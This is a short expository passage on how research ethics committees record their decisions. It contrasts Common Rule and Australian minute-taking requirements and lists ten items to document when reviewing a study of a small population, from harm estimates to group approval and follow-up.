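Under the Common Rule, a board's minutes must include the votes, the reasons for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and a summary of any disputed issues. A board that approves a study without dispute can leave out its reasons. The Australian guidelines ask for more, including the number of records, why consent is impracticable and how the committee weighed the public interest. For a study of a small population, a useful record would cover:

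1. **People and data:** which data the researchers will use, and whom the data describe besides the participants.
2. **Harm:** the estimated harm to participants, refusers and the group, with a range and the name of whoever made the estimate.
3. **Alternatives:** which less intrusive methods the committee considered, and why each would not do.
4. **Benefit:** the chance of success, the number of people it would help, and what other sources could supply.
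5. **Weighing:** the standard the committee applied, and whether its decision would change at the low end of the estimates.
6. **Refusals:** how many people refused, and what the researchers may not infer about them from relatives' data.
7. **Group approval:** who spoke for the group, on what authority, and who disagreed.
8. **Returns:** which results, care or money people will receive, when, and whether any of it depends on success.
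9. **Later uses:** who decides on new uses of the data, and what would stop the study.
10. **Follow-up:** members' votes and conflicts of interest, and a date for comparing the estimates with what happened.
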